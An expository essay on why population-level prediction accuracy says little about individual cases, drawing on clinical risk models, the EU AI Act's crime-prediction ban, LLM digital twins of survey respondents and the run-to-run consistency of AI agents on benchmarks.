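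It is also doubtful whether judges can follow the instructions. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin predicts that a high score will still make a defendant much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence.

The European Union has gone further and banned some predictions. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, prohibits AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and is still in force in 2026. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a police force that uses AI to predict riots or terrorism solely from individuals'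 biometric data.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the provision does not outlaw all crime prediction. The Act also exempts systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. A judge who considers a risk score together with a proven offence and a criminal record is therefore probably outside the ban.

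Under the Act, a system that predicted crime from personality alone would be illegal even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the aim is to judge people on what they have actually done.

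## Equally accurate models that disagree about the same patient

Even if a doctor accepts that a patient's risk is the rate among people who share certain characteristics with her, two competent research teams can estimate that rate very differently. Their models may have the same AUC even though one puts her above the threshold for surgery and the other below it.

Part of the uncertainty is chance in the outcome. Two women with identical test results may differ in whether their tumours are malignant, and even the best possible model based on those results couldn't tell them apart. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and a stated risk of 30% already expresses it. The rest is ignorance about what the best model is, or *epistemic* uncertainty, which means that the 30% may itself be wrong. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction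 for individuals*, divide this ignorance into three kinds:

- *Estimation uncertainty* comes from having a limited sample. Two teams that apply the same method to different samples of 400 patients from one hospital will get somewhat different formulas.
- *Model uncertainty* comes from the choices involved in building a model. One team may use logistic regression, and another a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
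- *Applicability uncertainty* comes from differences in measurements and populations. Hospitals may measure tumours differently, or one may treat more severe cases than another.

### 59,400 models and 100 patients

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much these uncertainties matter for women with a suspicious ovarian tumour. A model can help doctors decide whether to refer such a patient for specialised cancer surgery, and a common threshold for referral is a 10% risk of malignancy. They set aside 100 patients from the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and calculated each patient's risk with every model. All the models used the same six predictors: age, the size of the tumour, how much of it is solid, the level of a protein called CA125, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether the tumour has small outgrowths with blood flow.

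The team tested 594 scenarios, combining 33 ways of building a model, six ways of preparing the data and three sources of training data (hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö). For each scenario they drew 100 random training samples, which gave 59,400 models, then repeated this with larger samples. The ranges in this table cover the middle 95% of a patient's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the 100 patients.

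| Training patients | Range from sampling alone | Models that disagree with the majority decision | Range from all sources | Models that disagree with the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.46 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.41 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% | 0.39 | 11% |

A range of 0.39 is as wide as the gap between a 5% risk and a 44% risk. For one patient the range reached 0.99, so the models' estimates ran from almost 0% to almost 100%. The average AUC was .92 or .93 in every row, so the disagreement could not be seen from that average alone.

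### Why more data cures only one of the three

With 25 times as many patients, the range from sampling alone became about five times narrower, in line with the square-root rule mentioned earlier, but the range from all sources hardly changed.

With more patients, each method gets closer to the result it would produce with unlimited data, but that result differs between methods. Some models in the study only distinguished tumours above the median size, about 7 cm in Leuven, from those below it. Such a model treats tumours of 8 cm and 30 cm alike, whether it is based on 400 patients or 4 million. More data from elsewhere may not help either. The tumour was malignant in 37% of patients in Leuven, 23% in Malmö and 51% in Rome, so another million patients from Rome would mainly make the estimates for Rome more precise.

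Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, found the same problem in the records of millions of English patients. They rebuilt QRISK2, a model that British doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, then added information step by step. Among women whose estimated risk was 9 to 10% in the first version, the middle 95% had estimates from 4.4% to 16.3% in the last. Doctors in England consider prescribing statins from a risk of 10%. All versions had a C statistic, the equivalent of an AUC for events that happen over time, of .86 to .87.

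Two such estimates can both be right, because a model with more predictors puts the patient in a different reference class. But the largest source of disagreement was that the first version did not account for heart disease and stroke becoming about 4% rarer each year. When a patient's two estimates differ for that reason, the later version's is probably more accurate.

### How equal the models are

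The AUCs of the 59,400 ovarian models also varied, from .83 to .98 even with 10,000 training patients, so part of the 0.39 range is disagreement between better and worse models. One method of filling in missing CA125 values used the diagnosis, which a doctor doesn't know in advance, so some of the models may be unusable in a clinic.

A fairer comparison varies only the version of logistic regression. The 27 versions had AUCs between .89 and .93, and with 10,000 training patients, the range of their predictions for the same patient averaged 0.11. That is much less than 0.39 but nearly three times the range from sampling. For one patient, the range was 0.44.

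The larger samples also consisted of synthetic patients, which a computer program generated to resemble the real ones. With 400 real training patients the average range was again 0.46, but there were too few real patients to check the results for 10,000. The program worked from only about 1,000 real patients per hospital, so any chance differences between these groups persisted in the synthetic ones, however large the sample. Models trained on 10,000 real patients might therefore disagree somewhat less. But Barreñada and colleagues used the same six predictors throughout, and they think they probably underestimated the full uncertainty. The ranges would be narrower for a rarer disease.

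A model can also be worse for a particular decision than another model with the same AUC. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built models for 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a leg vein. Three of the models had an AUC of .84. For one patient, ridge regression (a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights) estimated a risk of 2.8%, a neural network 1.2% and ordinary logistic regression 1.1%. At the study's threshold of 2%, only ridge regression would flag this patient.

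But ridge regression gave all 6,087 patients a predicted risk above 2%, so it could not rule out a clot in anyone. The neural network put nearly two-thirds of them below 2%, and about 5% of those did have a clot. Ordinary logistic regression put only a quarter below 2%, and about 2% of those had one. Logistic regression is the best of the three for this decision, and a hospital that checked the results at its own threshold would have good reason to use it.

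Sometimes models disagree without any such reason. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images, mostly in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the most stable set, which classified blood cells, the 50 networks disagreed on 1.2% of the images. In the least stable, which looked for breast cancer in ultrasound scans, they disagreed on 50%. These figures count every image that even one of the 50 networks classified differently from the rest. Two networks picked at random from the least stable set would disagree on roughly 11% of the scans.

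Nearly all the networks in a set were statistically indistinguishable on the study's main test. But the test used only 156 breast scans, so networks with error rates of 7% and 17% could pass as equally good because there was too little data to tell which was better.

### Moving a model to another hospital

A model's AUC usually falls when another hospital starts using the model. The model may have fitted quirks of its original sample, and the new hospital may have different patients, scanners, laboratory tests and record-keeping. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes such a decline as an expected consequence of these differences.

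Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to hospitals, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of .76 to .83. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of .65. The AUC at individual sites ranged from .72 down to .54, which is barely better than chance.

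The decline is often much smaller. In *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, a review of stomach cancer models, the median drop was .029, and some models did slightly better on new patients.

Hospitals can also adjust the second version of Epic's model to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the adjusted model in four American health systems and found AUCs of .82 to .92. The same score still meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A patient with a score of 30 would set off the alarm in Michigan but not at Emory.

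### Whether a useful model answers the patient

A model can benefit patients as a group even if its estimates for each of them are very uncertain, though this seems paradoxical. Barreñada and colleagues argue that usefulness across a population is enough to justify basing decisions on a model. They think we may have to accept that two equally useful models will sometimes recommend opposite treatments for the same person.

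A made-up example shows how this is possible. Of 100 patients, 20 have cancer, and a hospital can choose between models A and B:

| | Patients | Of these, with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both models flag | 24 | 17 |
| Only A flags | 6 | 1 |
| Only B flags | 6 | 1 |
| Neither flags | 64 | 1 |

Each model flags 30 patients and finds 18 of the 20 cancers. The hospital does equally well with either, and far better than it would by picking 30 patients at random. But 12 patients would be treated differently if the hospital chose the other model.

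The reply depends on the model being useful, and a high AUC doesn't establish that. Barreñada and colleagues trained their preferred type of model on 100 different samples of 400 patients, and all the AUCs were between .89 and .93. But at the 10% threshold, some of these models were less useful than referring every patient.

Suppose the hospital uses model B, and a woman whom only model A would have flagged turns out to have cancer. The hospital can tell her that patients do better with model B than with no model, and that before anyone examined her, she stood to benefit as much as anyone else. That is a good reason to use a model, but it doesn't explain why she got B's decision rather than A's. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites the term "crisis of justifiability" for this problem.

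It is harder to say whether the hospital has wronged her. Lockfisch and colleagues cite the philosophers Creel and Hellman, who hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. They suggest that patients arguably have such a right, because the medical profession promises them consistent treatment based on evidence.

If the hospital had both models but consulted only one, it also ignored evidence about this woman's risk, because the models disagreed about her. Of the 12 patients they disagreed about, two have cancer, which is a risk of 17%. With a threshold of 10%, the hospital should refer all 12, including her.

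An algorithm called Reconcile uses disagreements in a similar way. It finds groups of patients for whom two models differ substantially and corrects the models using data on actual outcomes. In tests reported in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), the models ended up almost identical in all their predictions. So hospitals don't have to accept every disagreement. But the method assumes that both models' developers agree on the underlying data, so it can't determine whether patients from Leuven or Rome are the right comparison.

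Most hospitals have only one model, so they can't see which patients another model would score differently. Barreñada and colleagues therefore want doctors to use models to inform decisions rather than to make them, and to discuss the uncertainty with patients. This answers the woman better than the population argument alone, provided her doctor considers more than the score.

### Larger samples, visible uncertainty and abstaining

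Many models are based on so few patients that a larger sample would make their individual estimates much more precise. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, built a model of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack from the records of 500 patients. For one person, it gave a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 58%. The same method gave much narrower intervals with 40,830 patients. Meeting the usual minimum sample size isn't enough to make individual estimates precise. For the preferred ovarian model, that minimum was 359 patients, yet with 400 patients the range of risk estimates due to sampling still averaged 0.22.

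Riley and colleagues recommend that models show this uncertainty along with the estimate. They quote a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer. A consultant had told the member's family that the patient had a 70% chance of survival. The member said that knowing how uncertain that figure was might have led to different treatment. But not everyone wants or benefits from such information, and Riley and colleagues don't recommend giving it to every patient.

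The models' intervals also cover only sampling error. A doctor using an ovarian model based on 10,000 patients could show a patient an interval about 4 percentage points wide, although estimates from other models might differ by 39 points. The patient could easily take the narrow interval to mean that her risk is known almost exactly. Developers can show the uncertainty more honestly by also publishing estimates from several reasonable models, though they then have to decide which models are reasonable.

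A wide spread does not always affect the decision. For another patient in the blood clot study, the estimates ran from 3% to 37%, but all were above the 2% threshold. The spread matters most when it crosses the threshold, in which case a model can abstain. Lockfisch and colleagues combined up to ten networks and accepted a prediction only if all the networks agreed, leaving the other cases to doctors. The accepted predictions were more accurate and, for most types of image, more stable.

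Abstaining when the networks disagree means fewer patients get a prediction, and the networks can still be wrong when they agree. On chest X-rays they often made the same mistakes, which abstaining could not prevent. Abstaining also helps a patient only if her doctor has other evidence to use, such as another test or a specialist's opinion.

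## Correlations across people and correlations across questions

The tumour and violence models each predict one outcome, so researchers can only check them by comparing people. A language model that imitates a real person can predict hundreds of that person's answers, and then "the correlation between prediction and person" can mean at least four things:

- *Across people, for one question:* do the people with higher predicted ratings give higher ratings?
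- *Across questions, for one person:* does Ann give her highest ratings to the statements with the highest predictions?
- *Across group averages:* do the countries or age groups with higher predicted averages have higher actual averages?
- *Over time, for one person:* do Ann's ratings rise and fall when the predictions do?

The same predictions can score close to 1 on one of these and 0 on another.

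### Giving everybody the average answer

Suppose three people rate four statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and a lazy forecaster predicts the average rating for everyone.

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Prediction for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is important | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| I enjoy music | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| I enjoy big parties | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| I often lie to my friends | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
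| *Correlation with the prediction* | *.89* | *.95* | *.95* | |

The predictions correlate almost perfectly with each person's ratings across questions, because nearly everybody values honesty and few people admit to lying. They correlate perfectly with the group's average ratings. But they are useless for comparisons across people, because all three people have the same predicted rating for parties, and the predictions therefore can't show that Ann likes parties most. (A correlation with a constant is undefined, but researchers often count it as zero.) The predictions also never change, so they can't track anyone over time.

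To see why, split the rating that person *p* gives to question *q* into four parts:

$$x_{pq} = \mu + b_q + a_p + e_{pq}$$

Here μ is the average of all ratings, $b_q$ is this question's average minus μ, $a_p$ is the person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and $e_{pq}$ is the part of the rating specific to this person on this question. Ann's 4 for parties is the overall average of 4, minus 1 because parties are less popular than the other topics, plus 0 because her ratings are average overall, plus 1 because she likes parties more than others do.

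μ and $a_p$ are the same in all of one person's answers, so a correlation across questions depends mostly on predicting $b_q$ well, which anyone can do from a published survey. A correlation across people on one question depends only on $a_p$ and $e_{pq}$, the parts that make people different, because μ and $b_q$ are the same for everybody.

The lazy forecaster also looks good on a common measure of accuracy:

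$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average miss}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

The predictions miss by two-thirds of a point on average, and the scale has a range of 6 points, so their accuracy is 89%.

### The first digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that receives a lot of information about a person and then answers new questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each adult for about two hours, and a language model used the transcript to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

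The first version of the study reported an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the twins matched participants' answers 85% as often as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Because participants did not always repeat their answers, the twins matched fewer than 85% of them. Twins based only on demographic facts such as age and sex reached about 70% on the same measure.

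*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes Twin-2K-500, in which a second team published over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. The team's twins were 72% accurate on questions the model had not seen, which is 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own answers. The team did not compare these twins with twins based on demographics alone.

It is reasonable to allow for people's inconsistency, since a model can't be expected to predict a change of mind that has no discernible cause. But a model's accuracy can exceed a person's self-consistency. Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of answering "agree" to a question on any given day. Her answers on two days will match 68% of the time (.8² + .2²), while a forecaster who always predicts "agree" will be right 80% of the time. The forecaster's relative accuracy is then 118% (.80/.68).

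Dividing by self-consistency also raises the score of predictions that contain no information about the person. In a November 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues report that predicting the most common answer for everybody matches 59.3% of the survey answers. Participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, so this method has a relative accuracy of 75%. A relative accuracy of 85% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, though still better than this baseline.

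### The Columbia study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. The team was mainly from Columbia University and included four of Twin-2K-500's creators. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, meaning that the plans were published in advance. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job, and 1,784 people took part. *Science Advances* published the results in 2026. According to the Scimex news release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, the twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona.

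The team gave the same language model, GPT-4.1, different amounts of information about each person and used random answers as another baseline. The formula above defines the accuracy measure, and the third column converts it to a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Average miss on a 7-point scale | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the person's 500 earlier answers | .748 | 1.51 points | .197 |
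| Model with 14 demographic facts | .746 | 1.52 points | .145 |
| Model with no personal information | .734 | 1.60 points | .080 |
| Random answers | .629 | 2.23 points | .001 |

The last three rows are needed to interpret the twins' score of .748. Random answers score .629, and a model with no information about the person scores .734, so .748 doesn't show that the twins capture individuals fairly well. The 500 answers reduce the average miss by less than a tenth of a point compared with no information, and the difference from demographics alone is small enough to be due to chance.

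The correlation across people shows a clearer benefit, rising from .145 with demographics to .197 with the full set of answers. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. Still, it is low for a method that uses two and a half hours of questions, and a correlation of .20 narrows the prediction interval for one person by only 2%. Part of the correlation also comes from differences in question wording. Participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and a model can account for the effect of the wording without knowing anything about the person. The model with no personal information reached .080 this way.

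Personal information can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar age and background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, and a twin might predict 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point each time, but only the twin's predictions show who feels less in control. In the study's data on this feeling, the correlation rose from .105 with demographics to .555 with the full answers, while accuracy rose only from .892 to .907.

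An employer who wants to rank people would prefer the twin in this example. Someone who wants to know how one of those people feels would gain nothing from it unless they could correct its predictions, which are a point too high.

Peng and colleagues also criticise the twins for varying too little. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the model's generic answers than to the real person's. This is a serious defect if researchers survey twins instead of people, because the population will look more uniform than it is. Reduced variation is partly desirable for forecasting one person, however, because the best guess from weak evidence lies close to the average, as it did for job applicants. At a correlation of .20, the best guesses would vary only a fifth as much as people's actual answers.

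### Newer models and other data

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 answers. None of these beat GPT-4.1 overall, even though GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. The highest correlation they got was .232, by removing the randomness from GPT-4.1's answers.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on 17 tasks from the original Twin-2K-500 data. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, so even the best model only equalled the 2025 result. The correlations showed a milder form of the lazy forecaster's pattern. They were medium to large across questions for one person, but mostly below .30 across people for one question. In about half of the tasks, the correlations across people were no higher than random answers might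 produce.

It also matters which people a model gets right. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire for each person. With the posts, GPT-4's estimates of openness to experience were off by an average of 0.50 points on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population's scores. But random draws are an easy baseline to beat, because if scores follow a bell curve, they miss by about 41% more than predicting the average for everyone.

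Comparing the models with and without the posts is more informative. GPT-4's average error was 0.58 without them, so the posts helped a little. Another model, Gemma, did slightly better without the posts (0.47) than with them (0.49). Di Cursi and colleagues then grouped people by their actual openness. GPT-4's average error was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, so a model that rates nearly everyone as open will have a low average error but be badly wrong about the people who differ most from the rest.

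### The reply of the twin builders

Park and colleagues' 2026 revision reports much better results for twins that draw on rich information. It uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds the baselines missing from the early debate. The table shows how often each method matched a participant's answers to the General Social Survey. The last column rescales this match rate so that 0% is predicting the most common answer for everybody and 100% is the participants' own consistency.

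| Source of the predicted answers | Matching answers | Relative to self-consistency | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
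| The participant two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

These results are good evidence that the twins capture something about individuals. A method that gives everyone the same answer to a question can't be more accurate than always choosing the most common answer, so the interview-and-survey twins' additional 13.5 percentage points must come from differences between people. Park and colleagues also repeated one of the Columbia tests. Their demographic twins agreed with a generic simulation (75%) more often than with the real person (61%). Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed more often with the real person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

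Demographic twins reached a correlation of .73 with participants' scores on five personality traits, but these seem to be correlations across the five traits of each participant. If so, they don't show that age, sex and similar facts reveal who is more extraverted than whom. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of the study calculated its correlations within each participant, and the revision describes them as measuring the pattern of a person's traits. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a typical profile will correlate well with nearly anyone's. The errors support this reading. The demographic twins were off by 0.65 points on average, the same as predicting the sample average for everybody. Twins with interviews and surveys did better, with a correlation of .86 and an average error of 0.47. The participants' own answers two weeks later were off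 by 0.30.

In games where participants could earn real money by cooperating with or trusting others, the additional information didn't help. The twins with interviews and surveys missed by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, the demographic twins by 0.27, and the sample average by 0.28.

The two teams' findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Park's twins did well on attitudes, which are close to what people discussed in their interviews. Although the researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring another four in ten. The Columbia studies asked about new situations, such as an algorithm that screens job applicants, where earlier answers help less. Claude Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model in the Columbia comparison, which may explain part of the difference.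 Buyers of digital twins should ask for results on the kind of question they plan to ask the twins.

### Predicting group averages

For many purposes, such as choosing between two advertisements, a company only needs to know how groups will respond. As in hiring, errors about individuals partly cancel out, but only if they go in different directions. In the Columbia study, the twins' average answer to a question was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. A random sample of eight to ten real people would typically be about as far off. Using more twins wouldn't help much, because they share the same bias.

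Developers can also try to predict groups directly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures how far a predicted distribution of answers is from the real one. On questions its model had not seen, from surveys similar to its training data, an average of 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. Using the national figure, which anyone can look up, gives 5.6%, and a statistical model based on demographics gives 5.1%. This comparison is fair for a claim about groups, but doing well on it would not show that the model can predict a particular European's answers.

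Reporters can easily miss this distinction. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* ran in August 2026 under a headline about ChatGPT "predicting human thoughts", but the finding was that GPT-4 can anticipate patterns in many people's answers.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

Even a perfect correlation across people would not show how one person changes over time. Suppose three typists average 40, 60 and 80 words a minute and make 10, 7 and 4 mistakes a page. Across typists, speed and mistakes correlate at −1, because skilled typists are both faster and more accurate. But if each typist makes one more mistake a page for every 10 words a minute she adds to her usual speed, the correlation within each typist is +1. A manager who looked only at the differences between typists might tell them all to type faster to reduce their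 mistakes, which would instead increase them.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar made this problem prominent in 2004 with *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science*, using the mathematical concept of *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if measuring many people once gives the same statistics as measuring one person many times. This requires that everyone follow the same process and that its average and spread stay constant over time. But people differ from each other, and they change as they learn, age and recover from illnesses. Molenaar therefore concluded that most psychological processes aren't ergodic, and that findings about differences between people need not apply within any one person.

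Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured the discrepancy in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. They used six studies that had measured the same people many times, so they could calculate the same statistics across people and within each person. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variation around them was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. They warned that researchers may therefore overestimate how accurately group results describe individuals.

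Adolf and Fried (2019) replied that generalizing requires less than this debate had assumed. Their letter's title calls ergodicity "sufficient but not necessary". Ergodicity guarantees that *all* statistics match, but a researcher usually needs only one to match. For example, the typists' average speeds differ, so the process is not ergodic, but hurrying has the same effect on each of them. A researcher who measured how mistakes change with speed for two of the typists could correctly predict the effect for the third.

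The reply gives more reason to hope that group findings apply to individuals, but researchers still have to check whether the relation in question is the same for everyone. A survey that measures each person only once cannot show this, no matter how many people it includes.

Digital twins face a similar difficulty when circumstances change. 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which researchers from MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about topics such as public surveillance and universal health care. The best model inferred a person's current views correctly 78% of the time. The best result for predicting the same people's responses to a new hypothetical situation was 69%, compared with 86% for the participants' own consistency after two weeks.

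The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new situations from 40% to 63%. More rounds of interviewing did not reliably raise it further, and one model's accuracy fell from 62% to 59%. On health care, when GPT-4o predicted that someone's opinion would shift, it got the direction right 89% of the time, but it was right about whether the opinion would shift only 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. A detailed record of someone's opinions apparently contains little information about how much it takes to change them.

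### Ninety per cent of what?

On 12 November 2026, the New York company millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". Customers can give it a person's interview transcripts, emails or chats, and it assesses 50 traits and simulates how that person might respond in different situations. *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) says the company reports 90% predictive accuracy and says it checked the model's outputs against established psychological assessments and participants' later behaviour.

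The value of that figure depends on what it is a percentage of:

- If it is the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts, the base rate alone could account for it, as in the earlier example of calling every patient healthy.
- If it measures closeness on a rating scale, the lazy forecaster's 89% is nearly as good. In the Columbia study, demographics alone also gave 89% for the feeling of lacking control.
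- If it is relative to people's own consistency, the most common answer could already provide most of it, as it did in the General Social Survey.
- If it means that the model can tell whether a person is above or below average on a trait 90% of the time, it would be extraordinary, since that takes a correlation of about .95.

The last reading is hard to believe without strong evidence, given existing research. MoveTheNeedle.news cites an analysis of more than 85,000 people in which the kinds of words people used explained about 5% of the variation in their personality scores, equivalent to a correlation of .22. A modern language model can extract more from a text than those studies did by counting words in categories, but .95 is far higher than .22.

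The two checks the company mentions also measure different things, so a single figure of 90% can't describe both. A model's results could closely match those of a personality questionnaire and still predict behaviour poorly, because the questionnaire may do so too. To make the claim testable, millionways would have to name the behaviour in advance, test the model on people whose data it had not used, and publish the model's errors next to those of a forecaster who knows only the base rate or the person's demographics.

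Hiring shows why the choice of criterion matters. The company says several executive search firms have compared Thorsten-4's readings of candidates with their own assessments. Close agreement would show that the model assesses candidates much as recruiters do. To find out whether it can also predict who will do well in the job, researchers would have to follow the candidates after they start work.

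## What an AI system's success rate says about a single task

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Developers usually sum up an agent by the share of benchmark tasks it completes. Suppose agents A and B both score 50% on 100 tasks. Agent A always completes the same 50 tasks and always fails the other 50. Agent B has a 50% chance on every task, every time. For a task picked at random from the benchmark, the two compare like this:

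| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the first run | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds five times in a row | 50% | 3% |
| Succeeds at least once in five runs | 50% | 97% |
| Succeeds again after one success | 100% | 50% |

The two agents have the same average success rate, but we could distinguish them by running each one twice and comparing which tasks it completed. Agent A would complete the same tasks both times, while agent B would repeat only about half of its successes.

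Reoffending rates have the same ambiguity. We can't resolve it for prisoners, but we can investigate it for an AI agent by giving the agent the same task five times.

Real agents fall between A and B. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of Anthropic's Sonnet model on each of 87 tasks, with a success rate of 19.3%. If Sonnet had the same chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed five times in a row. It did so on 12 tasks, or 13.8%, so it is closer to agent A. But it succeeded at least once on 24 tasks. A single run could count any of these as solved, even though Sonnet failed at least one run on half of them.

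### At least once or every time

Researchers write *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of *k* tries at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* for the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With *p* = .80, at least one of three tries succeeds 99% of the time, but all three succeed only 51% of the time.

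A programmer with good automated tests can run an agent three times and keep a version that passes, so pass@3 is the figure she needs. A shop whose agent issues refunds needs pass^k, because every run affects a customer.

To estimate pass@k for a task from *N* runs with *C* successes, one can count how many groups of *k* runs contain at least one success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the formula:

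$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If a system succeeds in four of ten runs, 20 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, is 83%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)³ gives 78% with *p* = .40, but it underestimates pass@3 on average.

Using a benchmark average for *p* is a bigger mistake, because *p* has to be the success rate on one task. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each of 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. Each row of the table compares the results with what the formulas would give if every task in that row had the average chance of success.

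| Difficulty | Average success | At least once in three | Formula | All three | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32 tasks) | 40% | 56% | 78% | 22% | 6% |
| Medium (41 tasks) | 28% | 44% | 63% | 15% | 2% |
| Hard (34 tasks) | 14% | 32% | 36% | 3% | 0.3% |

On the easy and medium tasks, the agent was partly like A, in that it could do some tasks and not others. On the hard tasks, it was much more like B. It completed 11 of them at least once, but nine of those only once, so a single success on a hard task was weak evidence that it would succeed again.

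An agent can also be more consistent on some types of task than on others. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 and pass^3 in one category, which means it either passed all three attempts at a task or failed all three. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable in that category and more consistent in another.

Most published scores don't allow this kind of comparison. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the first-attempt success rate, too often from a single run.

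### Fifteen models, five runs per task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of repeated runs. The researchers gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks five times each. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

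Their measure of consistency uses the share of successful runs on each task, $\hat p_t$, and averages over all *T* tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task that an agent always completes or always fails counts as 1, and a task it completes half the time counts as 0. With many runs, agent A would score 1 and agent B would score 0. (With only five runs, agent B would average about .2 by luck.)

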